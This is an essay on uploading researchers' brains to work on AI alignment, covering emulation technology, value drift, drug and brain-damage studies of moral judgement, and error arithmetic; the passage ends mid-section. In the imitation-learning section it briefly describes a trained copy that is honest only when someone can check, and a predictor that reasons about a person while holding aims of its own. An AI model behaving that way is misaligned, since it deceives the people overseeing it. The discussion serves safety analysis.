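# Value drift in uploaded minds, and whether their errors would be correlated

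## Uploads and the plan to have them solve AI alignment

An upload is a running computer emulation of a particular person's brain, meant to think and act as that person would. Whole brain emulation, the technique that would produce one, involves scanning a brain and simulating its working parts closely enough to reproduce the mind's behaviour. Nobody has uploaded a human being, but some writers on AI safety have proposed uploading a group of trustworthy researchers, running the copies much faster than biological brains, and relying on what they conclude about making advanced AI safe.

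Such a plan depends on the uploads' values as well as their intelligence, because they would be advising on choices that affect everyone and working too fast for most people to follow. It matters a great deal whether they still want what the researchers wanted, both when they start and after years of work.

### From a brain to a running emulation

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online discussion notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, divides uploading a brain into scanning, translation and simulation. Scanning produces detailed images of the brain. Translation turns the images into a model of which cells there are, how they connect and how each one behaves. Simulation runs the model on a computer.

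*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory work involved. Researchers first record activity in the living brain, because they cannot tell from the wiring alone how strongly or quickly each cell responds. After death, they preserve the tissue with chemicals, slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron through the images and people correct its mistakes, which produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses where they meet. Modellers then write equations for the cells and synapses, adjust the unknown values until the model's activity matches the recordings, and connect the model to a simulated body and surroundings. This whole sequence is the upload process, and the person whose brain is used is the original. The original does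 not survive the process with present methods, because the brain has to be sliced.

Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation, which matters for trust. A simulation matches the outputs of the system it copies, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but the diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

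### Why uploads appeal to people who worry about AI

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what people actually want. Developers train a modern system by rewarding the outputs they like, rather than writing out its goals, and the system can learn to earn the reward for reasons they never had in mind. They can notice this in a weak system and try again, but they may not get the chance with a system far more capable than they are.

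Human values are already present in human brains, and the hope is that a close enough copy of a brain would preserve them without anyone having to define them or understand how they work. An upload would have only the values the original person really had, and a faithful copy of a cruel person would be cruel, so the plan also depends on choosing the right people.

The rest of the plan's appeal is that uploads can be copied and sped up. Once a scan exists, its owners can run as many copies of one good researcher as they have computers for. They can also run each copy fast, so that subjective time (time as the upload experiences it) passes more quickly than calendar time. A team of uploads could perhaps gain an extra century to work before a rival laboratory finishes its next system, which a biological team could not.

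### Having an AI do the uploading

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the alignment problem, considered a version in which an AI does the difficult engineering. This AI would be a "Task AGI", a powerful system that carries out particular jobs for its operators and has no sweeping goals of its own. In *Faithful simulation* (2016), he asked how to specify the job of scanning a person and running a copy that is not insane.

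He put the question in general terms. Let D be some physical process that would produce trustworthy and valuable information if it ran for long enough, such as a good researcher thinking. Let S_D be a faster simulation of it. The simulation is adequate if using S_D in place of D gives an expected value within some small amount ε of what D would have given:

|E[value using S_D] − E[value using D]| ≤ ε

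This condition doesn't require the upload to think the same thoughts as the original. It couldn't anyway, because the brain is almost certainly chaotic, so tiny differences soon grow into different trains of thought. Whether a departure is harmless or ruinous depends on what people wanted the brain for. Yudkowsky's example of a ruinous one is a slight but consistent skew in how the AI models serotonin, a signalling chemical, which turns the upload into a psychopath. He also wanted a standard of faithfulness that the AI could check on neurons and small patches of cortex, because testing its methods by running millions of whole brains for ten seconds each might create and kill millions of people.

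*Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website that hosted much of the early writing on alignment, gives the reason for uploading researchers. A pivotal act is an action that makes a large positive difference even a billion years later, and in practice the term means something that decisively improves humanity's chances with AI. One of the entry's examples is an AI that uploads fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. At that rate, they would experience a century in less than four days and complete 5,000 researcher-years of work. This would not guarantee success, since the researchers could still fail, but they would have decades or centuries to work instead of having to rush. The entry compares the situation to a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for disastrous. Uploading the researchers changes the aces still to come from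 10% red to 90% red, though these percentages are illustrations of the hope rather than estimates.

Asking an AI to help solve alignment by uploading people is somewhat circular, because the operators must already trust the AI with a human brain at a level of detail they cannot check. Yudkowsky's answer is that a narrow, well-specified task is easier to make safe than a general mandate to do good. That seems right, but much of the danger then lies in whether the uploads are faithful copies.

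### Davidad's proposal

In 2023 David Dalrymple, a researcher better known as davidad, proposed that people do the work themselves, with AI as a tool. His talk (Dalrymple 2023, in *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines*) combined three approaches. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue so that ordinary light can resolve its fine structure, and fluorescent tags show which receptor molecules sit at each synapse. Experiments on organoids (small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a dish) and on slices of human brain show how structure relates to activity. AI then fills in the quantities that the images don't determine.

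Later that year, Davidad discussed the plan in a dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), with Anders Sandberg (co-author of a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation), Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the organiser, who writes as jacobjacob. The organiser opened with the case for uploading. People who want AI to go well usually try to slow AI down or to make alignment researchers more productive, and uploading would run the researchers themselves faster. OpenAI at the time planned to build an automated alignment researcher for much the same purpose, but a human upload might come with a better guarantee about its values than a language model does.

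Davidad thought human uploads might be possible before 2040, given unlimited funding. He roughly estimated the cost at $120 billion for 600,000 microscopes working for ten years, or about $3 billion if much faster X-ray imaging could capture enough detail.

The dialogue also discussed a shortcut, training a very large neural network to predict brain activity instead of reconstructing the brain. Thiergart was wary of this because such a network might match human recordings closely while working differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in situations outside its training. This is the diary problem again, with better data. It is why the proposal requires emulation, where the copy's good behaviour is supposed to have the same causes as the original's.

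In the comments, davidad conceded that uploads produced by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories, because nobody knows how to simulate the lasting synaptic changes that learning requires. One commenter replied that such an upload could use the skills it already had but could not master a new field over weeks and months, and that alignment research consists almost entirely of that kind of learning. Davidad was unsure how much this mattered, since it may be possible to break hard problems into pieces small enough for minds that cannot form memories. But he doubted that even uploads that could form memories would save the world, and he had stopped pursuing uploading.

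Readers also argued over who would volunteer to have their brain destroyed for an uncertain copy. One expected the volunteers to be atypical and possibly fanatics. Others pointed to astronauts, mountaineers and the terminally ill. In any case, a project that needed fifty excellent alignment researchers would have a very small pool to choose from.

### Where the technology stands

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Their review of five species gives roughly this picture for late 2025:

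| Animal | Wiring maps at synapse level | Running models |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* (302 neurons) | About ten complete maps | Some basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Adult fruit fly (about 140,000 neurons in the female brain) | Complete maps from both sexes | Whole-brain models that predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing still in progress | Models of particular circuits |
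| Mouse (about 70 million neurons) | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Proof-of-concept models of cortex |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | Large runs that test hardware and copy no one's brain |

The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording neural activity lags behind mapping, and no one has yet captured more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution, even in the worm. The plan also depends on speed, but running a mammal-sized brain model even in real time, let alone 10,000 times faster, already strains the memory of current machines and the links between their chips.

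Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on emulating small nervous systems, says in McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists still have not managed to emulate the worm's brain activity. He concludes that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to do it. Models that make a simulated worm crawl do not contradict him, because crawling is much easier to reproduce than the activity of the whole brain.

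In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself, and eating. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something much more modest. The team joined an existing model of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model, activity spreads through about 140,000 simplified neurons for 15 milliseconds, and the software reads the activity of a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body. Those signals steer separate controllers, which move the joints.

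The controllers produce most of the movement a viewer sees. Engineers had already trained them to imitate the movements of real flies, so for walking the brain model only supplies "forward" or "turn". A fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons, but Eon used only a few and partly chose their links to the body by hand. The visual system that flickers in the video had little effect on behaviour, and Eon itself calls it "decorative". A short script with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have triggered the same controllers and produced a very similar video. The video is therefore weak evidence that the brain model works, though it does not show that the model fails.

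There is better evidence for the brain model on its own. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, researchers tested the model's predictions by switching on particular neurons in live flies, and some predictions held while others failed. The same article explains that little of the model was measured. The connections and the number of synapses come from the map, but another program predicted each synapse's chemical messenger from images, and every neuron received the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure them cell by cell. Eon adds that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger and arousal are largely missing. Without these, a simulated fly responds to sugar the same way whether or not it has just eaten, and a simulated person would lack much of what people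 mean by character.

In September 2026, Google Research and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026). It includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. In November, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) described a project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting. Training a model to match recordings, however accurately, does not by itself make it an emulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense.

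Forecasts vary widely. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain within two years of its fly emulation, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* (2026). *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press article by a co-author of the 2025 report, estimates that a mouse wiring map alone would take about five years and $100 million, and expects a human emulation in the next few decades. Neuroscientists in general are more pessimistic. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them, and the median forecasts for emulation were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. The median respondent gave only about a 40% chance that the structure of a preserved brain would be enough to build an emulation from, even in theory. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and the survey took place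 in autumn 2024, so the dates don't reflect later improvements in AI's usefulness for research. But even if human emulation arrived fifty years before the median date, davidad's version of the plan would come too late for the AI systems it was meant to precede. The version in which an AI does the uploading avoids that objection, but it requires the AI to exist first.

### Copying errors, value drift and shared failures

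Suppose the engineering works and fifty uploads are running. Whether anyone should rely on them depends first on whether they started with the right values. A copying error is a difference between the upload and the original that is present from the moment the upload starts running. Giving every neuron the same firing threshold, as the fly model does, would introduce an enormous number of these errors, though most might not affect what the upload cares about.

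An upload can also begin well and change later. Value drift is a change in an upload's values, after it starts running, that the original person would not endorse if well informed. This definition leaves out changes the original would endorse, because people change their minds for good reasons and a researcher who learned nothing in a century of subjective time would be useless. Davidad's upload without memory is the extreme case of an upload that doesn't learn. It has little room to drift and, for much the same reason, little ability to do research.

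Drift and copying errors can both produce a misaligned upload, one whose values differ from the original's enough to change important choices. Operators can undo drift by resetting the upload to an earlier saved state, but a reset doesn't fix a copying error, because the saved state already contains it.

Several uploads might also fail together. Fifty researchers can catch one another's mistakes if the mistakes differ. But if all fifty were uploaded with the same scanner and modelling software, and then spent the same subjective decades in the same virtual institute, their errors might be correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together or point the same way. A unanimous vote would then be little more reliable than a single opinion.

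No human uploads exist, so no one can settle any of this by examining one. The evidence is indirect and comes from biological brains, artificial neural networks and argument.

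## How copying a brain could change a person's values

Most of what the upload process loses will probably have nothing to do with values. An upload with a poor sense of smell can still do alignment research and want what the original wanted. The dangerous losses are those that change what an upload cares about while leaving its intelligence intact. Operators would notice a confused upload and switch it off, but they might for years trust an intelligent one whose values had changed.

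### What a scan leaves out

Copying a brain starts with preserving and imaging it, and according to a standard argument, these steps can ignore most of the brain's chemistry. People react in a fraction of a second, and chemicals diffuse too slowly to get far in that time, so quick thinking has to depend on synapses and on voltages across cell membranes. Davidad accepts roughly this much in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, but he denies that a map of shapes and connections is therefore enough. Membranes contain proteins, such as the receptors that turn a chemical message into an electrical one, and he expects at least dozens of kinds to behave differently enough to matter. A scan would need to measure how much of each kind there is all over each neuron. He thought it about 70% likely that these proteins would be a blocker, and about 30% likely that glia (the brain's other cells,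 which support neurons and adjust how they signal) would be.

The fast X-ray imaging in davidad's cheaper plan can distinguish very few kinds of molecule. The plan would work only if researchers could predict the receptors from the size and shape of cells and synapses, using a rule learned from slower, more detailed imaging of sample tissue. Such a rule would give each synapse the receptors that are usual for synapses that look like it. If unusual receptors helped make the original person unusually patient or honest, the upload would lose their effect and be a little closer to an average person. Nobody knows how much of anyone's character depends on such details, though davidad thinks that a lot of memory does.

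The argument from reaction times also has a gap. One commenter on the dialogue objected that most of the thinking that matters takes minutes, not seconds. The objection is even stronger for values, because moods last for hours and loyalties for years. A process far too slow to help someone catch a ball could still affect their moods and loyalties.

Steven Byrnes (2023) collected several slow or odd processes of this sort in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. One involves oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that controls hormones and basic drives. While a baby suckles, these neurons in its mother's brain all fire together every few minutes, and the resulting pulse of oxytocin releases her milk. No synapses or electrical junctions connect the neurons to one another. Physiologists needed about two decades to build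 a model that reproduced the pulses. In that model, the cells release oxytocin and another chemical from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals. A modeller with only the wiring diagram would see unconnected cells and have no reason to make them fire together.

Another of Byrnes's examples is learned disgust. An animal that eats something new and feels sick hours later will avoid that food, apparently because certain neurons in the cortex keep a chemical trace of the taste for three to eight hours. Tests of those neurons that lasted only a few seconds would miss this. Byrnes also points to metabotropic receptors, which set off chains of reactions inside a neuron instead of letting current into it directly. They can change almost anything about the cell, including how it learns and which genes it uses, over almost any length of time. Most receptors for serotonin, dopamine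 and oxytocin are metabotropic, and some evidence suggests that all three chemicals affect how people treat one another.

Byrnes argues that modellers who don't know what a component is for cannot tell whether leaving it out is harmless. His example is an upload that cannot learn to dislike a food, a loss he says hardly matters in itself.

He also quotes the opposite view, from the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. Hanson argues that because brains evolved to process signals, the features of a cell that carry signals should be fairly well insulated from the rest of the cell. Artificial ears and eyes already rely on this insulation. His argument is a good reason to expect that most of a cell's chemistry doesn't matter. But an artificial ear sends signals to a living, otherwise intact brain that can learn to interpret them, so it is weak evidence about replacing the parts that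 make someone afraid or affectionate.

### Guessing how the cells behave

Modellers next have to fit their equations to recordings, because they cannot measure most of a cell's properties directly. This is difficult even for small circuits. Researchers know the wiring of the thirty-odd neurons that control a lobster's stomach, but according to a book that Byrnes quotes, decades of experiments and computer modelling have not fully explained what the circuit does. The same neuron can also behave very differently in two animals, so a measurement from one brain may be wrong for another.

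A participant in the davidad dialogue worried that with enough adjustable numbers, "endless parameter-fiddling" can make a bad model fit the data so well that its flaws are hidden. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that many different settings fit the same recordings, so the recordings aren't enough to determine which settings are right.

A project would have trouble recording some of the situations that matter for values. It could record a volunteer solving puzzles, chatting and looking at upsetting pictures. It could hardly record the same person deciding whether to deceive a government, or discovering that they now think 10,000 times faster than everyone they know. Two settings of the model that produce the same behaviour on the puzzles may lead to different decisions about the deception, and the modellers would have chosen between them more or less by accident.

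Byrnes would deal with this by working out what each part of the brain does before trying to copy anyone. People who understood what a circuit does could judge which details it depends on and go back to measure them. He admits that this understanding would create another danger, because an upload's owners could use it to enlarge the cortex tenfold or replace the normal human drives with a wish to raise the share price. If nobody understands how an upload works, its owners can do little except run it, because most changes would break it. Byrnes would prefer that kind of upload for safety, but he doubts that anyone can make one.

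### The simulated body

An upload would also need some kind of body and surroundings, at least to stay sane. A living person's body constantly sends the brain hormones and signals about hunger, pain and heartbeat, and the modellers would have to decide how much of this to reproduce. Simulating a permanently calm body would be convenient but might be a mistake.

*Moral judgment and hormones* (Freitas and Osório, 2022) reviewed twenty studies of cortisol, oxytocin and testosterone, and found a trend towards an association between these hormones and moral judgement, which varied with the person and the setting. People with more cortisol, a stress hormone, made fewer altruistic choices, but only in highly emotional dilemmas. A later trial, *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others*, gave 180 adults oxytocin, the closely related hormone vasopressin, or a placebo through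 the nose. Oxytocin increased the guilt and shame they felt about deliberate harm and made them less willing to approve of harming someone for a greater good, while vasopressin had neither effect.

The evidence on testosterone is less consistent. An early study linked naturally high levels to a greater readiness to sacrifice one person for several, but *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that a later preregistered experiment found the opposite. So hormones probably do matter, but if a simulated body had the wrong hormone levels, nobody could predict which way the upload's judgement would shift.

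### A working cortex without the rest

These gaps may not be spread evenly over the brain. The cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of reasoning and language, has a fairly uniform structure, so a method that works on one patch has a good chance of working on the next. The older regions underneath, which produce drives and feelings, contain many small groups of cells with unusual properties, and several of Byrnes's examples come from them. Success is also harder to recognise in these regions, because it is much easier to check whether an upload has solved a problem than whether it gets angry at the right times. The detailed samples of mouse and human wiring that exist so far both come from the cortex.

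A rushed project might get the cortex working first and use crude substitutes for the rest of the brain. This would remove the main reason to trust an upload, which is that it contains whatever produces love, conscience and second thoughts in people. The resulting upload could reason like the original person and talk fluently about morality while caring little about what happened to anyone.

The cortex stores what a person has learned, including moral rules and decades of habit, and these might still keep an upload behaving decently for some time. Psychologists have studied the moral judgments of people who know right from wrong but whose feelings about it are impaired.

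### People with damage to the prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low behind the forehead, near the middle. It connects the cortex to deeper regions that produce the bodily side of emotion. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people who had suffered damage to this area on both sides of the brain as adults. Their general intellect was mostly normal, with IQs from 84 to 143. But their relatives said they showed very little empathy, embarrassment or guilt, and disturbing pictures barely affected how much their skin sweated. The researchers compared them with twelve people who had brain damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people.

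Everyone judged fifty scenarios. Eighteen had no moral content, and in eleven the harm was indirect, as when someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other twenty-one were "personal", meaning that someone did harm directly, for example by pushing a person off a bridge to stop the boxcar. The patients judged the first two kinds normally. In the personal scenarios they were more likely to approve of the harm, with an odds ratio of 2.81 against the healthy group and 3.30 against the other patients. (The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no.)

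The whole difference came from thirteen hard cases, such as smothering one's own baby to save a group of people, where the odds ratios were 4.70 and 5.38. If a healthy person approved of such an act 40% of the time, an odds ratio of 4.70 would mean that a patient approved about 76% of the time. In eight easier cases, such as abandoning a baby because it is a burden, all six patients and nearly everyone else said no. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving as many as possible, but lacked the feeling that usually holds people back when these rules conflict.

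The sample was only six patients, but *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine other studies with similar results, in people with this damage, other frontal injuries or a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. The patients also pay too little attention to intentions and judge actions mainly by their outcomes, according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of brain-damage studies.

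Not all brain damage makes people more calculating. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave similar dilemmas to people with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and imagination. These patients approved of sacrificing one person less often than healthy people did, and skin measurements showed that they were more emotionally aroused. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that patients like the original ones rejected unfair offers more often than other people, which looks like too much emotion, not too little. The game used real money and the dilemmas were hypothetical, so nobody knows what these patients would do in a real version of the bridge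 dilemma.

This is quite good evidence that moral judgement can change while intelligence stays the same. An upload with a similar fault would pass a mathematics test and could recite the original's principles, yet might approve a drastic plan that the original would have refused. But these injuries destroyed a whole region on both sides of the brain, so they are much better evidence about large local failures than about the slight errors that a competent upload process would spread over billions of cells.

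### What a dose of citalopram does

Drugs are a closer comparison, because a drug that affects serotonin acts wherever neurons release it, much as one wrong number in a model of serotonin would affect the whole upload. Citalopram, a common antidepressant, slows the removal of serotonin from synapses. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) compared it with a placebo and atomoxetine, which acts on a different chemical, in healthy volunteers. There were 24 volunteers, according to NEJM Clinician, and each took all three at different times without knowing which was which.

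People who took citalopram, a drug that increases serotonin signaling, were less willing to approve of harming one person to save many. Siegel and Crockett (2013) report in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* that this happened only in emotional, hands-on dilemmas, and almost entirely in people who had scored high on a test of empathy. The same error in a serotonin model might therefore change one upload's values and leave another's mostly the same.

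Five years later, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, replaced the imaginary trolleys with electric shocks. Each volunteer made 172 choices between amounts of money for themselves and numbers of painful shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger, and knew that the experimenters would carry out one of the choices. The researchers summarised each person's choices with a formula. Leaving out a term for the dislike of losses, the value of a change that brings Δm more money and Δs more shocks is

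ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where κ measures aversion to harm. Someone with κ = 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit. A person is indifferent when the money per extra shock equals κ/(1 − κ), so κ can be read as a price.

Among 89 people, one dose of citalopram raised the price people put on shocking a stranger from 44p to 73p per shock, and the price they put on being shocked themselves from 35p to 60p. In another group of 86, levodopa, which raises dopamine, reduced people's usual tendency to spare strangers more than themselves. That effect was weaker and only just statistically significant.

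Citalopram nearly doubled the price, but people differ a lot in how averse they are to harming others, and the published statistics imply that the drug moved the average person by about half a standard deviation. This would take someone from the middle of the range to about the 68th percentile. The volunteers on the drug were, if anything, nicer, and they remained well within the normal human range.

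Other experiments give a mixed picture:

| Study | What the volunteers took | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition* | One dose of citalopram or placebo (41 people) | 20% more cooperative choices in a prisoner's dilemma, but the true figure could plausibly be anything from 2% to 37% |
| Cerit, Schuur and colleagues (2015), in *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers* | Six days of tryptophan, from which the body makes serotonin, or placebo (47 people) | No significant effect in the ultimatum game, and a trend in the unexpected direction |
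| *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects* (2023) | Several weeks of a close relative of citalopram, or placebo | Less sensitivity to reward and punishment when learning, and no other significant difference in thinking or emotion |

Even the direction of the chemical change is uncertain. *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions* notes that a single dose of such a drug can paradoxically lower serotonin in some of the brain areas that normally receive it. Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, found that using a drug to reduce negative emotion changed volunteers' choices but not their opinions about harm. An upload with a similar fault might give all the right answers in an interview but still make different choices.

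The drug studies make Yudkowsky's worry about a slight skew in serotonin believable, but they don't support his example of an upload that becomes a psychopath. The shifts were modest and depended on the person, and some went away or never appeared. People who took the drug for weeks looked almost normal, but that is not very reassuring, because a living brain can adjust to a change in its chemistry. An upload could adjust only if the modellers had also reproduced the mechanisms of adjustment correctly.

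### Fever, drink and injury

*Human Minds are Fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is much more pessimistic. It argues that a small dose of LSD, magnetic interference with the amygdala (a region involved in fear and aggression) or the loss of some prefrontal cortex can transform someone's moral outlook. Specifying a simulation that keeps behaving like a particular human might then be as hard as teaching values to an AI directly, which would defeat the purpose of uploading.

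Commenters pointed out that some of this was exaggerated. Even if amygdala damage is common among serial killers, it doesn't follow that most people with such damage become killers. One commenter noted that doctors are still very poor at predicting how a given injury will change a given person. Another thought brains were remarkably resilient, since randomly corrupting a computer's memory breaks the computer too.

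Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose own proposal the post criticised, replied that if small errors in a simulated person produce obviously wrong behaviour, the person is easier to get right, because observers can quickly rule out the bad versions. This works only for faults that show up in behaviour somebody is watching, and not for an upload that seems normal until it has to choose between its principles and several million lives.

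The best reason for optimism is that people are still recognisable to their friends after high fevers, drunkenness, sleepless nights and minor strokes. The brain's temperature and chemistry vary all the time, even with meals, so it would be surprising if character depended on much finer differences. An upload no more impaired than a researcher with a slight fever would still be very useful.

I would give this argument real weight if copying errors were like the problems brains evolved to withstand. Natural selection favoured brains that could cope with fever, ageing and small bleeds, but there was no such pressure to cope with a uniform 5% error in one type of receptor, or with an adrenal gland replaced by a constant. Fever and drunkenness are also temporary, whereas a copying error in an upload would persist. *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Khemiri,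 Guterstam and colleagues, 2012) found that 20 people with alcohol dependence approved of more sacrifices than 20 healthy people of the same sex, age and education. That comparison can't establish that alcohol caused the difference, but it suggests some caution about citing drink as proof that character is safe. It also leaves open whether many small errors would cancel out or add up.

### Learning a person from the outside

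All these losses come from trying to rebuild the brain's machinery. One could instead train a neural network to copy the person's behaviour. A commenter on Byrnes's post described a version of this called "lo-fi uploading", which would start with a mouse. Cameras and sensors would record everything the mouse did, and engineers would train a network to control a simulated mouse until it behaved like the real one. They could then train another network to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan. On this view, receptor proteins are too far removed from behaviour to be worth measuring.

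The drawback is that nobody knows why the network behaves as it does. Suppose a researcher was honest in thousands of recorded situations, and in nearly all of them a lie would soon have been discovered. A network that learned "be honest" and one that learned "be honest when someone can check" would predict those records equally well. The two would behave differently when the copy was running alone at enormous speed and nobody could follow its work, which is the situation the whole plan depends on.

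Thiergart had much the same objection to training on brain activity. Davidad agreed with her, though he thought it would be slightly better than training on words, because brain activity reveals more about what produces the behaviour. In situations that a trained network's data don't cover, its behaviour depends on built-in tendencies that have nothing to do with the person.

Another participant in the dialogue distinguished human-like systems from "humanish" ones, which look similar but work differently. He was fairly hopeful about avoiding humanish systems because he guessed, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that the simplest way to fake many things is to be them. That may be true, but a network only has to imitate the parts of a person that its training measures, so it could still differ from the person in other ways.

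Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, takes the problem seriously but still favours learning by imitation. He starts from Yudkowsky's argument about an alien actress. To play a human convincingly, she would have to work out what the human would do, which would require her to be cleverer than the human but not to share any of the human's aims.

Training creates a similar situation because prediction is harder than simulation. A simulation of someone only has to produce one thing they might say next. In training, the network usually has to estimate how probable each possible action is, and training scores it on the probability it gave to the one the person took. Getting those probabilities from a simulation would mean running it many times and counting the results, and long sequences of actions would take too many runs to be practical. Training may therefore favour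 a system that is smarter than the person and reasons about them instead of simulating them. Wyeth isn't sure that such a system would have long-term goals of its own, but he doesn't think anyone could rely on it to behave like the person in new situations.

His remedy is to make prediction easier. If the person's next action were certain, predicting it would take no more work than simulating it, and the alien actress would have no advantage over an honest copy. So he would give the network detailed recordings from the person's brain and body along with the situation. The network could then just read off a decision the brain had already made. To prevent this, the trainers would supply older and older recordings as training went on, so the network had to work through more of the person's thinking by itself. He would also start with an untrained network instead of adapting a large existing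 model, so the copy would be unlikely to begin much smarter than the person even if the rest of the plan went wrong.

This method is ingenious, but the difficulty seems to return near the end. As the recordings get older, they reveal less about what the person will do, and a finished upload has no fresh recordings. The method works only if the network has become a real copy by then and training does not reward it for becoming something else. Wyeth adds that the recordings must also cover everything in the outside world that could affect the person. Otherwise the network has to learn to predict the world too, and training again rewards it for being more than a copy.

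One commenter doubted that a theory of how networks behave in unfamiliar situations was close, because machine learning researchers have struggled with this for years. Wyeth replied that both practice and theory were improving quickly. Even if he is right, a network's failure in an unfamiliar situation could be harder to spot than a copying error in an emulation. A damaged emulation might become callous or depressed in ways people have seen before, but a network that had only learned to predict someone might show no human signs that something was wrong.

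## Whether small errors inside one emulated brain cancel or add up

A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and an emulation would probably get nearly all of them slightly wrong. If some synapses release a little too much serotonin and others a little too little, the errors may largely cancel. But if they all release a little too much, the errors add up, and the upload is in effect permanently on a drug. Two emulations with equally large errors at each synapse could therefore behave very differently.

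Yudkowsky argues in *Faithful simulation* that chaos rules out an exact simulation, so modellers have to allow some departures. An obvious rule is to allow any departure smaller than thermal noise, the random jostling of molecules in every warm brain. Adding a single phonon (the smallest unit of vibration) to a neuron would easily meet this rule. Nobody's character can depend on so small a change, because heat constantly disturbs every neuron far more.

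But the errors in a simulation might all push neurons the same way, whereas heat pushes them in no particular direction. Even if each error is small enough to satisfy the rule, together they could still shift something important about the whole brain.

### The arithmetic

Yudkowsky gives no figures, but the calculation is short. Suppose that each of N synapses has an error with average b (the bias) and standard deviation s (the spread). If the errors are independent and their effects simply add, the total is about

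Nb ± s√N

The systematic part, Nb, grows in proportion to the number of synapses. The random part grows only with the square root of that number, because most of the positive and negative errors cancel. The systematic part is therefore larger whenever

b/s > 1/√N

With 10¹⁴ synapses, √N is 10⁷, so bias dominates once it exceeds one ten-millionth of the spread.

This threshold marks the point where bias overtakes random error, but harm may begin only at a much larger bias. Suppose the spread is 10% of a synapse's normal serotonin release. At the threshold, the random and systematic parts each come to about a hundred-millionth of the brain's total release, which is far too little to matter. If the average synapse released 1% too much, the whole brain would release 1% too much, and the random part would be a million times smaller. Experiments would have to determine whether 1% is harmful, but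 the drug studies of moral judgement suggest that even a much larger change in serotonin has modest effects.

The calculation is more useful for deciding where a project should focus its effort. For anything that depends on the sum over the whole brain, removing a bias of 1% could help a great deal, while halving the random error of each measurement barely helps.

### Errors that are neither independent nor additive

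Real copying errors would not be independent. Modellers cannot measure every synapse, so they would probably give the same settings to all cells of one type, and any mistake in those settings would appear in every such cell. If there were 2,500 types with independent mistakes, averaging over the brain would shrink the error by a factor of 50, instead of the ten million expected if every synapse's error were independent. If the errors at any two synapses have a correlation of ρ, and the error at one synapse has a spread of s, the spread of the average error cannot fall below about s√ρ, however many synapses there are. With a correlation of only 0.01, that limit is a tenth of s.

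Some brain functions, such as controlling a hormone or a basic drive, may depend on a small group of cells rather than on all 10¹⁴ synapses. Averaging over a hundred cells reduces random error only tenfold, so such a group could go noticeably wrong even if its errors had no bias.

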